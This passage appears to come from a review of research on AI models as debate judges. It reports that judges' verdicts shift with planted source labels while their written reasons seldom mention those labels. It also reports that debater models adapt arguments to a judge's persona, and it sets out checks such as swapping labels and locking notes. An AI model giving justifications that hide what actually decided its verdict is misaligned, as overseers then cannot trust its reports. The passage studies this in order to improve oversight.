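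The results suggest that models exaggerate the role they are assigned. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85 percent of the time with no assigned belief and 13 percent of the time with a false one. It evidently knew many of the answers it got wrong when assigned a false belief, whereas a person who held that belief would not have known them. After the debate, it was right 8 percent of the time with a false belief and 93 percent of the time with a true one, so the assigned belief shifted its accuracy by 85 percentage points.

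Carro and colleagues also formed small groups of one person and two AI judges. AI judges with true beliefs were 62 to 66 points more accurate than those with false ones, while the gap among people was 27 to 32 points. Anyone who used these AI judges to estimate how strongly people cling to their beliefs would have put the effect at about twice its real size.

To check more directly whether personas imitate people, Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the same sessions that the human judges had seen. In consultancy, a persona raised agreement with the matching person's verdicts from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. In debate, agreement was 67.9 percent without a persona and 66.1 percent with one. After debate, the people were right about 70 percent of the time and the AI judges with personas about 78 percent, so the two groups would have agreed on roughly 61 percent of claims even if their mistakes had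 been unrelated. The higher accuracy is good for oversight, but it also means the personas did not reproduce many of the people's mistakes.

Personas can affect the debaters as well. In one of Rahman and colleagues' set-ups, the debaters saw the judge's persona and were told to use it to their advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to choose the side that a judge's persona would favour over the side they had favoured themselves. (Only the debaters were given the persona, and the real judge was told to stay objective.) If debater A talks about small-town freedom because the judge's profile is rural and Republican, a coder will find that value in the judge's reasoning too, but the judge may only be repeating the debater.

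### Planted labels and what the judges wrote

Researchers first studied whether models mention their influences in ordinary question answering. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model could follow a hidden cue to an answer and then write reasoning that defended the answer and omitted the cue. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models that reason at length before answering. These models also seldom revealed the hints that had clearly influenced them, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?*

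Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, brought this kind of test to AI judges. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a made-up sentence about where each text came from, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the two labels. They measured the shift in verdicts in the same way as D, and counted how many of the written reasons mentioned the label. These are some of the more striking results:

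| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human or AI author | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
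| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Black or White author | 3 | 46% |

When Claude 3 Haiku judged pairs of stories labeled as written by an educated and an uneducated author, the labels decided the verdict for at least 65 of the 100 pairs, yet only about 3 of its 200 written reasons mentioned education. Authority labels had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, whose verdicts shifted by 18 points when one answer was attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source, but it never mentioned the expert. Across all models and labels, verdicts shifted by an average of 23 points for stories and 18 for answers, while the judges mentioned the label in 2 percent of their reasons for stories and 10 percent for answers. A smaller study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), had already found that date and source labels shifted verdicts and that the justifications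 never mentioned them.

Labels for social groups produced a different pattern. An author's gender shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned it. Ethnicity also had little effect, but Qwen3-235B mentioned it in almost half of its reasons for the factual answers. A coder who took those mentions at face value would have thought that ethnicity was one of the judge's main concerns. (A small overall shift could hide individual verdicts that moved in opposite directions, but nothing suggests that this happened on a large scale.)

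How often a judge mentions a label also depends on the task. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its reasons when judging factual answers and 5 percent when judging stories, although the date shifted its verdicts by about 30 points in both tasks. Researchers therefore need to test a model on political debates to learn how openly it writes about party when judging them.

Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt asked for the chosen text first and a brief reason second, so the reasons couldn't have influenced the verdicts. The low rates are good evidence about justifications written after the verdict, but weaker evidence about judges who reason first, like those in the debate experiments.

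### Newer judges and unwritten reasoning

All six of those judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers with planted cues. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often the verdict changed when the prompt didn't, and subtracted that share from the share that changed with a cue. They called a cue a bias only if the difference was clearly more than 5 percentage points.

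By this standard, popularity no longer biased any of the five judges, even when the prompt claimed that 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer. Nor did the order of the answers or the name of a famous model. But the newer judges still reacted to emotional tone and citations at least as strongly as two judges from 2024 or earlier did. They tended to mark down answers with citations, which may have been sensible because the citations were invented and some looked implausible. All five also marked down good answers that contained padding, whereas padding and jargon had helped debaters persuade Liu and colleagues' human judges.

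These tests count changed verdicts, so they don't show whether a judge that marks down a gloomy answer would mention the gloom. Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Marioriyad and colleagues tested party labels.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer and no explanation. Most such models are language models that developers have retrained to give probabilities instead of text. The eight models picked the better answer about as often as the 2026 language models did, so a model can compare two texts well without writing out its reasoning.

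A judge doesn't need to write much to be partisan, either. A model may need written steps to do a long calculation, but it doesn't need them to notice that Democrats wrote a bill. More complicated influences may also go unwritten, such as a judgment that B's study is unreliable because of who would like its results. And if a prompt forbids any mention of the parties, the judge's written reasons could contain no identity considerations while its verdicts stay as partisan as before.

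For a coder, this mainly reduces the value of silence, which counts against an influence only if the judge usually writes such influences down.

### Checking the text by changing the labels

AI judges' reasoning is still worth reading, because it can reveal an influence nobody had thought to look for. If a judge writes that one debater "sounds like a lobbyist", a researcher can rewrite the speeches in a plainer style and see whether the verdict changes.

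Such checks are cheap. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgments by the 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28. Debate transcripts are longer than pairs of answers, so judging them would cost more, but still far less than paying 1,200 people.

Researchers can also use these checks to measure how informative a judge's reasons are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judge rules on 200 political debates twice each, the second time with the party labels swapped, and writes 400 justifications. Swapping the labels changes the verdict in 50 debates. Sending the same prompt twice changes it in only 6, so the labels account for most of the 50. The judge mentions a party in 8 of the 100 justifications from those 50 debates and in 12 of the other 300. So 40 percent of the justifications that mention a party come from debates where the verdict changed, compared with 24 percent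 of those that don't. Researchers can only guess at such rates for human judges. They can also check directly whether an AI judge's verdict changed in a particular debate, so they may not need to infer it from the justification.

Tapwal and colleagues tested a way to make the written reasoning matter more. The judge first writes notes on each text, with quotations, then has to score the texts from those notes alone, without changing them. The judges, five small open models, compared two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers first mislabeled which kind of software had written each paraphrase, then gave the true labels. After the correction, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 5 to 22 percent with locked notes.

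Some of this improvement may not carry over to debate. When they saw no labels, the judges with locked notes correctly called the paraphrases equal 82 to 94 percent of the time, but a debate judge usually can't give that answer. Tapwal and colleagues also report no margins of error. Structure alone didn't protect the judges from padding. When they had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency but didn't lock their notes, padding shifted their verdicts by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt. Perhaps the criteria let them justify rewarding length by calling it completeness.

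In a political debate, a researcher could have the AI judge lock its notes before it learns which party backs which side. The party labels could then affect how the judge uses the notes, but not their content. If D were still 0.25, the notes would not fully explain the judge's verdict.

Typed decision models give no written reasons for a coder to read. They may become popular, because the 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests typically cost 37 times as much. A claim of majority support biased five of the eight typed models, and the researchers could discover this only by changing the prompt and comparing the verdicts.
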